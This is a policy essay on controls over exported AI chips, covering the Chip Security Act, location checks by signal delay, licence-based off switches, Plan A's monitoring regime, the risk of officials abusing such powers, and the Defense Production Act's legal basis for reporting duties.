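The Chip Security Act would give BIS better ways to learn whether exported chips have gone missing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed version for the defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The chip bills changed little before congressional leaders cleared them in December, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but the final wording may differ from the June version.

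Under the June version, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced data-centre chip that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to an arms-embargoed country or another destination that Commerce names. Commerce could demand different mechanisms for different regions and companies. An earlier version gave Commerce 180 days to set the requirement, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

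| Accepted proof | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or inventory | Somebody counts the chips at the approved site | The count is valid only for that day |
| Sworn statement | An American-based company, its subsidiary or another trusted entity confirms that it can account for every chip | Commerce depends on that company's honesty and record-keeping |
| Signal from the chip | The chip answers a trusted server, which measures the delay | The chip must be online and its secret key must stay secret |

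Commerce could also accept other methods that prove the point "with significant confidence", so a company might comply without any of its chips sending a signal. A data centre that passed regular inspections, for example, might not have to tag anything, although Senator Warren has described the bill as tagging every chip that leaves the country.

Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could also require companies to report any chip whose location they fail to confirm, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs so that a fault such as a broken cable isn't treated as smuggling. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

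Huizenga's bill would not require anyone to disable a chip, and it provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. But the bill doesn't plainly forbid Commerce to require these features, and it lets the department add "enhanced" mechanisms after later reviews. People who fear that tracking will lead to off switches could ask Congress to write "may not require" instead. American owners have firmer protection, because the bill's duties apply only to exports and transfers abroad.

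### Measuring distance by signal delay

A server at a known location can estimate how far away a chip could be by sending it a message and timing the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip answered. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a one-millisecond round trip puts the chip within roughly 100 km of the server.

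Network congestion or a slow processor can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick reply is strong evidence of where the chip is, but a slow one is very little evidence.

Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a data centre near Singapore. The island of Hainan in southern China is about 2,000 km away, so a signal to Hainan and back would need at least 20 milliseconds by fibre. A reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was within about 1,000 km, which rules Hainan out. Radio signals travel faster, about 300 km in a millisecond, so a cautious official would allow for 1,500 km, which still falls short of Hainan.

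The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within two milliseconds could be in either country. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which the machines in a data centre keep checking that their neighbours are still present. The owner can then show that the machines are still together, though not exactly where they are. Engineers quoted in the article doubt that any one method suits every case.

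A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, unplugged or in China, but BIS could use missing responses to decide where to inspect first. If operators couldn't explain the missing responses at 2% of the 2,000 sites in the earlier illustration, inspectors could begin with 40 visits instead of 4,000.

The checks would cost little. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed, at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimate of less than $1 million is plausible only if existing cloud servers can do most of the work, as they did in a demonstration on H100s. Even the highest figure is about 0.003% of Nvidia's current yearly data-centre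 revenue.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

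Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop."

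The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the three kinds of proof, Infobae reported. MIT Technology Review judged them the hardest to evade. If both are right, a company that chose inspections or sworn statements would pay more for weaker proof. It might still do so if its customers objected to software that reports on their chips.

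On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI computing to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery.

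It is now hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, since Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, is requiring them. But 100,000 GPUs is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers would face, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia would also be policing customers it profits from. The industry can still fairly object that nobody has tested such a system worldwide against owners who want to defeat it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the trade associations are demanding proof at global scale before they will allow the deployment that could provide it. Commerce could resolve this by starting with the largest foreign sites, since the bill allows the requirements to vary by region and company.

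The industry's other objection is that foreign customers will not trust chips that report to Washington. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI calls allies' existing worries about American technology unfounded but warns that the bill would worsen them. ITI objected especially to a reference to "workload verification methods", which might have revealed what customers were computing. Huizenga's June text does not contain that phrase. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, so the concern about sales is reasonable even if the technology is safe.

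Location checks could also make trade freer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that owners could use them to prove that their chips had not gone to forbidden buyers, which would reduce the cost of compliance. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce would have to consider looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms. A Malaysian company that now needs a licence because BIS fears diversion might then get its chips sooner. People who support markets can also support tracking, as the conservative Heritage Foundation did when it published a commentary in favour of the bill, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). Free-market supporters should insist that Commerce loosen the rules, because the bill requires only recommendations.

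### Checking what the chips are doing

To enforce a domestic reporting duty, officials need to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report. It rates the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms, including these five for monitoring. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

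| Mechanism | What officials could learn | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, power and network use | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Workload classification | Whether the chips are training AI | Usable now with cooperative owners, near-term against evasion |
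| Customer identity checks | Who is using the computing power, and for what stated purpose | Near-term, mainly because providers must coordinate |
| Metering on the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research and development |

Billing records are probably enough to check most reports from developers that rent their chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 94 million chip-hours, and a cloud provider could hardly overlook an order of that size. Billing records are less useful for checking a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres. An inspector there would have to compare the company's records with its power use and the number of chips on the site.

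Software that classifies workloads would be less reliable in practice than its accuracy suggests. Researchers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but suppose that only 50 of 1,000 large workloads are training runs, and that the software is wrong 5% of the time about both training runs and other jobs. It would flag about 48 training runs and 48 other jobs, so half its alarms would be false. The government could use these alarms to decide whom to question, but they wouldn't be reliable enough to justify punishment.

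### Off switches and licence checks

A smuggled chip keeps working even if officials know where it is. Infobae reported that Foster therefore plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each processor check its licence before connecting. Reuters had already reported in 2025 that he planned to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

After Chinese authorities raised questions about its chips in 2025, Nvidia stated that the chips had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. The security objection to kill switches is strong, because a feature that lets an authorised person stop a chip is also a target for attackers. If many data centres obeyed the same command, an attacker who stole one key might be able to shut them all down. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that an earlier version of the Chip Security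 Act could lead policymakers to require kill switches.

This objection doesn't apply to checking a chip's location by signal delay, which needs no off switch or backdoor. Some engineers also think they can restrict a chip without a stop command. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed a design in which each licence permits a limited amount of processing and the owner has to renew it periodically. An attacker who broke into the licensing office couldn't instantly stop chips whose licences were still valid. The office would still be a target, though, because an attacker could block renewals, or steal the key that signs licences and issue them to smugglers.

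*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three ways to build the meter that such a licence would need:

- Designers could spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which would have to approve part of its work. At 40,000 transistors a block, they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The number of blocks provides backup, but each one is physically exposed to tampering.
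- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure could supervise the chip. It would be easier to protect, but it would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
- Manufacturers could adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain. This would be the cheapest method and the easiest to defeat, since engineers designed the counters for finding faults.

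None of these is ready for a legal mandate. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that widespread deployment would take another four years. If the firms began in January 2027, metering would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A simple licence check at start-up should be easier to build than a meter, but it would still have to withstand attacks by an owner with plenty of time and money.

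The taxonomy recommends hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than tamper-proof hardware. That is sensible for a treaty under which inspectors visit every site, but much less useful against smuggling, because no American inspector will see the broken seal on a chip hidden in China.

Foster's bill would also have to settle how long a licence lasts. A one-week licence would soon stop a smuggled chip from working, but a week-long failure at the licensing office would stop honest owners' chips too. Every day that 100,000 H100s stood idle would waste about $13 million of computing time at the rental price used earlier. A 90-day licence would protect honest owners from most failures but give smugglers up to three months of use. Whoever set the term would also decide how quickly the government could cut off an owner it disliked.

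## Examine who would hold the power and how it could be abused

Officials who can cut off a smuggler's chips could use the same power against a company they dislike. Milder controls carry a smaller version of this risk because they all give someone information or a veto. Anyone judging a proposal should consider how careless, self-interested or hostile officials would use it, because the people who drafted it will not always run it.

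### The public-choice argument

Public choice is the branch of economics that assumes politicians and officials pursue their own interests, much as business people do. A regulator may want a bigger budget, a quiet life or a well-paid job in the industry later. Voters will blame her for a disaster she allowed but will rarely notice a useful product she delayed, so she has reason to be too strict.

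Lobbying makes this worse, because a bad rule often brings large gains to a few companies and small losses to everyone else, which is how regulatory capture starts. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of five leading AI developers $5 million a year but keeps out a rival that would have taken $200 million of their combined yearly profits. Each developer gains an average of $35 million a year, even if the rule makes nobody safer. If prices also rise by $1 a year for 300 million customers, the customers lose $300 million in total, but no single customer loses enough to justify hiring a lobbyist.

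AI companies are helping to design their own regulation. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision Is Still Ours* reports that the chief executives of three leading American AI companies published proposals within five weeks in June and July 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory outside tests for every model above a compute threshold, with legal power to block releases. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. People outside the free-market camp also worry about the industry's influence. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites the US AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with AI companies as evidence that the government had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with and led by industry".

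None of this proves capture. Amodei's rule would bind his own company, and an executive can sincerely want a rule that also suits him. An industry-funded regulator is more worrying, because the companies could threaten its budget. But a captured regulator can be too lenient as well as too strict. Some of the most successful lobbying over AI chips has been against new rules, as when Nvidia helped get the Gain AI Act removed from the defence bill. The risk of capture therefore justifies looking closely at who designs and pays for a control, but not rejecting all controls.

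Critics also warn of mission creep, in which officials use a power for something other than its original purpose. In February 2026, for example, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, on which BIS based its reporting rule, against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The newsletter ExoBrain reported that the Pentagon was demanding the removal of safeguards it had accepted when it signed the contract in July 2025. Even Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, objected to the threat. Critics who expected the law behind the reporting rule to be used for other purposes could fairly claim they were right, although the Pentagon didn't need chip controls to make the threat.

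### Could regulation make AI more dangerous?

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people who fear AI should not want governments in charge of it. He says politicians care little about harm that is far in the future or falls on foreigners, and that they want powerful AI for their own purposes, including war. He therefore expects them to speed up the most dangerous uses of AI while restricting ordinary beneficial ones.

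The best reply to Tabarrok is that governments that want AI for war will pursue it with or without a safety law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, adds in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that officials who lack good tools will use bad ones in a crisis. But Tabarrok's point still counts against some controls more than others. A confidential register of large clusters would show a government where to find computing power worth requisitioning, while a rule requiring the government to disclose its own large training runs would show the public what the government was building.

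In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn predicts that early rules will aim at the wrong dangers, so safety researchers would spend time on compliance instead of useful work. Officials also tend to favour what they can easily see and measure, which helps large organisations with legal departments, including those pushing hardest to build more capable systems.

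This is a strong argument against a licensing office that must decide which safety methods are acceptable. It is much weaker against a duty to report a training run's compute and test results, because the developer can still choose its own methods. But a reporting form can turn into a list of approved methods over time, so a law should limit the questions officials may ask.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Adam Thierer doubts that rival states would obey international controls, and fears that a global regime strong enough to make them obey would itself be a grave danger. His doubt has some historical support, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons.

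But that treaty had no inspectors, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than a laboratory. Inspections can therefore address Thierer's worry about cheating, but they make his other worry worse, because a regime that can catch a determined government cheating can also watch everyone else. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to solve both problems.

### What Plan A would require

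In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China slow AI development together, delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Even the plan's supporters don't expect governments to adopt it soon. It is a useful test because it includes strong versions of most of the controls that free-market critics fear.

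Scott Alexander describes the hardware rules in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though he is not a neutral source because some of his writing went into the plan. Chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, and both governments would send auditors to check. Customers would need further permission to resell their chips. The governments would also use sales records to trace existing chips, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%. They would then move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Eventually the chips would run software that let either government halt them at any time.

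The group's *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides these data centres into two kinds. Inference centres would run only approved models. Research centres would train new models, and nearly all their code, algorithms and experiments would be public, though the models' weights and some of the training data would stay secret. Companies would still own the research centres, but any member of the public could buy computing time in them and get the same access as the companies' researchers.

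Companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks published research is a safer substitute, because a criminal needs far less compute to strip the safeguards from a finished model than to train a new one from published code.

| Part of the plan | Power it creates | Intended check on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration and licensing | Officials decide who may buy or resell AI chips | Many companies in several countries get a share |
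| Inspections and monitoring | Auditors learn what data centres are doing | Each government inspects the other |
| Remote halting | Either government can stop the chips | Fear of retaliation |
| Ban on new open-weight models | Users depend on AI in monitored data centres | Published research lets many companies build similar models |
| Bans on dangerous research | Regulators decide what developers may try | The public sees the evidence and can challenge the decision |

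The scenario itself also expands the plan beyond chips, as a critic worried about mission creep might predict. In the 2030s, according to Alexander, the governments would confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor heavily.

### The charge of central planning

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team, quotes and answers nine objections to the plan published by Krier, who works at an AI company. Krier mainly objects that a small elite would decide which research to allow, cap the world's compute and robots, and create scarcity from which the state would profit. He would let societies proceed by trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. He also argues that the plan's monitoring, designed to catch countries that break the agreement, does little to catch officials who abuse it.

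The team replied that the plan has no central planner and would not nationalise AI companies. They said it would put more companies and countries at the frontier, and that private developers would work out how to make AI safe while regulators banned only the most obviously dangerous practices. They also claimed that the plan would allow more trial and error, since society would have ten extra years to study AI before superintelligence arrives.

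Krier and the team mean different things by trial and error. Krier wants many people to try things without asking permission. The team wants regulators and researchers to have time to learn from each step before anyone takes the next. The team's version is better suited to irreversible mistakes, but it depends much more on regulators being willing to admit they were wrong.

Krier exaggerates when he calls the plan de facto nationalisation, but he is right that it needs a good deal of central control. The team points out that several of the limits would use tradable permits, so the market would allocate the scarce capacity. Officials would still decide how many permits to issue, which is the most important decision. In the discussion of the reply, one member of the team admitted that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone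 who expects them to do it badly.

The plan would also create new interest groups. Every American would receive a yearly dividend linked to compute, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Krier worries about a state that depends on permit revenue, and such a state might well keep permits scarce to raise their price. But voters whose income rose with compute would press for a higher limit, even if safety experts wanted a lower one. Public-choice reasoning therefore suggests that officials could set the limit too low or too high.

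*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out a problem separate from the charge of central planning, which is that the plan has no settled procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they reach a deal. A member of the plan's team replied that even this would improve on the present situation, and that they would gladly accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. Without one, the plan leaves a great deal to the discretion of two leaders, each of whom could cripple the other's data centres.

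### What monitored inference would expose

The plan's most serious threat to privacy is its monitoring of inference. Governments would verify the agreement by tapping the optical cables that carry data in and out of the data centres. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that this would let them read the data as ordinary text. If people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, as the AI Futures Project expects, a government with that access could read about most economic and political activity.

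The plan does offer some privacy through zero data retention, which means that the provider doesn't store a user's questions or the model's answers. *Is it Actually a Deal?* lists the worldwide limits on how much computing could run on these terms:

| Privacy terms | Maximum computing power, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| Zero retention on a probabilistic basis | 100 million |
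| No such protection | 100 billion |

If all three categories reached their limits, about one-millionth of the computing power would be fully private. The first limit is about a fifteenth of what Colossus 2 already holds, or one chip for every 80,000 people in the world. One chip can run a small model for many people, so this might still be enough for simple questions. But under the group's transparency plan, only models behind the frontier could run with true zero retention, so anyone who wanted the best model would have to give up that protection.

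A member of the team defended the plan by comparing it with the alternatives. He expects surveillance to be worse if one company or government wins the race to superintelligence, and thinks that only a complete shutdown of AI development could arguably be safer in this respect. He also made two large concessions, writing that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more inference under zero retention.

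The first concession would carry a serious risk. When a reader predicted that terrorists would use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, a defender of the plan replied that they probably would eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst. The ban therefore cannot be dismissed as a grab for power, because it protects against a real danger, although it also reduces privacy.

Other participants argued about whether officials can already read people's conversations with AI. One pointed out that the American government could in theory obtain anything people type into a model in a large commercial data centre. Another answered that officials must now ask the company for records and give a reason, so an official without a good reason would have to lie. A tap would let officials read the conversations without giving anyone outside the government a reason.

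The second participant has the better argument. A company that receives a demand can refuse, go to court or tell a newspaper. Even if it gives in, somebody outside the government knows about the demand. With access to the cable, officials could read messages without anyone outside the government knowing, and the time it takes to write requests would no longer limit how many people's messages they could read.

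In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that people's chats are already monitored. OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees debated whether to tell the authorities, and the company's leaders decided not to. The case shows that AI companies read some conversations and, if a warning would have prevented the attack, that a company's privacy rules can do terrible harm. But it doesn't show that the state already has the same access as the company, since OpenAI had to decide whether to hand the information over.

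The surveillance objection is strong against monitoring inference, but it does not apply to most chip controls. Officials can keep a register of data centres, or check that a chip is still in Singapore, without reading what users type.

### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander also answers fears of dictatorship with his comparison to addictive medicines such as Xanax. Few people would say that registering and inspecting drug factories and pharmacies has made the country a police state. He guesses that the plan would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for regulatory annoyance. His first estimate was from the 40th percentile to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted suggested the 20th to the 95th.

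The comparison works well for registration and inspection. Governments already use these powers on many industries, and only a few large companies make or host AI chips in large numbers. Registers for medicines did not lead to dictatorship, which is evidence against the claim that a chip register must.

The comparison with medicine works badly for the rest of the plan. A drug inspector who counts pills learns nothing about a customer's business plans or political opinions, and no official can make all the Xanax in the country stop working at once. The medicine rules also extend beyond factories to pharmacies, which have to record each sale of a controlled drug in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Patients may accept this for safety, but it makes medicine a poor example of inspecting suppliers while leaving customers alone.

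Alexander lists what followed from banning cocaine outright, including police raids without warning, street searches and drug cartels. New open-weight models would be illegal under Plan A, so their legal status would be closer to cocaine's than to Xanax's. He answers that nobody would search people's computers, because the ban would apply to the companies that train the models. That is reasonable while training costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Limiting enforcement to those companies would become harder if small groups could train dangerous models on cheap hardware, and Alexander accepts elsewhere that stopping them could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions".

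He also argues that the January 2026 export rule already contains similar controls, but that rule places no duties on American buyers.

### Would a government keep the checks?

Alexander accepts that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it. For example, it could ban open-weight models without making companies publish their research. One participant in the discussion of *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued more generally that for every plan that shares power there is an almost identical plan that doesn't, and that the governments in charge would always prefer the second.

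"Always" is too strong, since governments sometimes accept limits on themselves, either because voters demand them or because today's leaders expect to be in opposition one day. A member of the team also replied that several governments sharing power would be much less bad than one dictator. But the argument is right about the incentive, and Plan A is particularly vulnerable to it.

The plan's main protection against a corrupt regulator is the publication of AI research. If an official punished a company for its politics, outsiders could compare the company's work with its rivals' and see that the official had no good safety reason. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic account, calls this openness the "beating heart" of the plan. Yet in the discussion of the reply to Krier, a member of the team said full transparency was not essential and looser versions would also fit.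 According to the transparency plan, the leading AI companies and much of the executive branch would dislike it.

Many officials would want to remove the most important check on their power, and the rest of the plan could run without it. A law could reduce this serious weakness by making the powers depend on the check. For example, an order to halt a data centre could lapse after ten days unless the government had published its evidence.

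The agreement with China might also fail. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, one of the planners estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040. The foreign auditors would then presumably go home, but each government could keep its registers, taps and halting software. Such a treaty should require both governments to shut down their domestic monitoring if it ends, although by then neither could easily force the other to comply.

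Supporters of the plan may also want to extend it. In the discussion of its launch, one reader urged governments to punish researchers who share advanced AI knowledge. A member of the AI Futures Project objected that this would restrict speech and make public debate about safety worse, but said he was open to stricter measures if they became politically possible and someone could limit the harm. He was being open-minded about a danger he takes seriously, but a control on chips could lead to a control on what scientists may publish.

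Mowshowitz, who does not endorse the plan, grants that its expansion of government power carries obvious dangers. He thinks the real disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming, and that people who doubt it should reject the plan. He is right that a greater danger can justify greater powers. But the danger doesn't make officials more trustworthy, so people who fear superintelligence have just as much reason to insist on checks.

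### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how much power the American government already has over a finished model. Alexander writes that officials feared people would use Fable for hacking and terrorism, and let it return after Anthropic promised extra safeguards.

The government based the suspension on export law, whose main purpose is to control what foreigners receive. A model sold online can have foreign users from the first day, so a power over exports can easily become a power over the whole release. The suspension didn't depend on a chip register, a location check or an off switch. Export law also isn't the only option. A LawAI memo has eleven sections on existing powers the government could use to oversee AI, although it deliberately includes some that would face serious legal challenges.

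The episode therefore supports the AI Futures Project's claim that the state already has great power over AI companies. It is a good answer to the objection that a reporting duty would introduce government control to an industry that has been free of it. But further powers could still do harm. As one reader told Kokotajlo's team, a president who uses emergency powers against a company uses up political support and may lose in court. A regulator with a routine power to halt chips would face much less resistance each time. Export law also let the government block a product but gave it no way to read what the product's users typed.

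Critics can reasonably call the suspension mission creep, since officials used a trade law as a substitute for a licensing system that Congress had never created. They can also complain about secrecy, as Kokotajlo's team does when it objects that the public couldn't see how the executive reached its decision or whether the model was really more dangerous than its competitors. This makes it hard to say whether the suspension was justified. An expected wave of cyberattacks would be a good reason to withdraw a model for a few weeks, but a grudge from the Pentagon's contract dispute would not.

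Some evidence suggests that officials were not acting on a grudge against Anthropic. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and officials let Fable return once they had the safeguards they wanted. A government that mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic would probably have kept Fable off the market longer. This is only modestly reassuring, because a company that knows officials can withdraw its next product may avoid criticising them.

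Congress could pass a law specifying who may suspend a model, what evidence they need and how quickly a company can appeal. The law would reduce the danger of abuse only if it replaced export controls as the way to suspend models. Otherwise, officials could keep using export controls whenever the new procedure was inconvenient.

### Which safeguards would last

A safeguard offers little protection if officials can drop it as soon as it gets in their way. The most important differences between safeguards are whether dropping one would be visible and whether anyone outside the executive would have to agree.

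| Safeguard | How officials could get round it | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| A promise not to look at certain data | Look in secret | Very easily |
| Public reporting | Classify the report or publish it late | Easily |
| A narrow purpose | Reinterpret the purpose | Fairly easily |
| An expiry date | Persuade Congress to renew the law by habit | With a public vote |
| Judicial review | Plead national security, or ask Congress to limit the courts' role | With some difficulty |
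| Divided authority | Put allies in charge of both bodies | With difficulty, if the bodies are independent |
| Equipment that never collects the data | Install new equipment | With great difficulty |

A promise of privacy is the easiest safeguard to drop if the government already has the technical means to break it. The government can do so without a vote, and the people affected may never find out. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan's zero-retention rule has this weakness. The plan includes elaborate arrangements to stop the two governments from leaving the agreement, but nothing similar to make them respect users' privacy.

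It is better to keep the data away from officials in the first place. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to do this. The data centre's owner would keep its own records but commit to them in advance, so that it couldn't alter them later without detection. Inspectors would choose some records at random, and a secure computer would check them and report only in a format that both sides had agreed on. The inspectors would learn only whether the owner had broken the rules.

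Random checks can detect forbidden work while exposing few of a company's records. If forbidden work made up 1% of the records, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it made up 0.1%, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. A government that says it must be able to read every record should explain why sampling would not be enough. Sampling can't reveal work that the owner left out of the records, so inspectors would still need to compare the records with the site's chips and power use.

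Public reporting requires few resources and can expose favouritism, but a government can always claim, sometimes correctly, that publication would help an enemy. A law could keep companies' technical details secret while requiring officials to publish how many reports they received and how many orders they issued, against whom and for what stated reasons. If officials stopped publishing the totals, Congress and the press would at least know that something had changed.

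The best way to limit reports on training runs to a narrow purpose is to ban other uses of them. A stated purpose such as "for AI safety" is too vague to prevent much misuse. A law that bars BIS from using the reports for procurement, tax, immigration or contract disputes gives a court something definite to enforce. BIS's 2024 proposal was too broad by this standard, because the agency also wanted to use the reports to decide which models to encourage for the defence industry.

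Courts can protect companies only if a case reaches them in time. A developer may lose a great deal if its model is off the market for three weeks before a judge considers the case. Export controls are especially hard to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review. An order to suspend a model or halt a cluster should therefore expire within days unless a judge approves it. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, so requiring their approval would prevent crude abuses more reliably than subtle ones.

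An expiry date makes Congress reconsider a power, though members may renew it without much thought. It also limits how long the power is available to a government that nobody foresaw. If there is a 5% chance each year that a government will come to power and abuse the control, the chance that this has happened is about 23% after five years, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a power that seems safe under the current officials can be dangerous if it is permanent. Expiry is much more useful for a legal duty than for hardware, because software that can halt a chip stays on the chip after the law expires.

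Dividing authority is the best protection against abuse of the strongest powers, but it depends on how the law divides it. Under Plan A, either government could halt the chips alone. That deters cheating between rivals but doubles the number of governments that could abuse the power. If each had a 10% chance of misusing it, independently of the other, the chance that at least one would misuse it would be 19%. If both had to agree before a halt, the chance of joint misuse would be 1%, but either could also block a halt in a real emergency.

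A domestic law could require two keys for a halt, one held by the agency and one by a judge or an independent board whose members the president can't dismiss at will. Similarly, Ball's private intermediary could hold developers' reports and release them to BIS only when the law's conditions were met. The two bodies would have to be independent in practice, because requiring a second official adds little protection if both owe their jobs to the same president.

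## Check whether the control is lawful

When a company challenges a federal rule, a court usually considers constitutional objections only after finding that Congress gave officials the power to make the rule. A chip control can fail at either stage. If officials lack the power, Congress can grant it by passing a law, but it cannot override a constitutional right that way.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

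President Biden's reporting order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Section 705, which appears in GovInfo's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025), allows the president to require reports, subpoena records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when this helps to administer or enforce the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It would allow routine visits to data centres only if they served one of those purposes, for example by checking a company's reports.

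Before using this power, officials must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, they may not publish its answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. A company that wilfully refuses to answer risks a $10,000 fine, which is trivial compared with a $520 million training run, but an executive who refuses also risks a year in prison.

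Free-market critics think presidents have stretched the Act. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt* urges Congress to consider reforms before renewing it. These are reasonable policy objections to the Act but weak legal arguments against a survey, because Congress wrote industry studies into the text. BIS still does these studies. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that BIS would work with the Pentagon to survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing.

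A permanent duty to report every quarter is harder to defend than a single survey. A developer would argue that Congress authorised studies of what industry can supply to the military, not supervision of AI safety. BIS could answer that its 2024 proposal also served defence planning, but critics distrust that broad purpose. If BIS limited the reports to safety and promised not to use them for procurement, developers would be better protected but the link to the Act would be weaker. Congress could avoid this trade-off by passing a separate reporting law.

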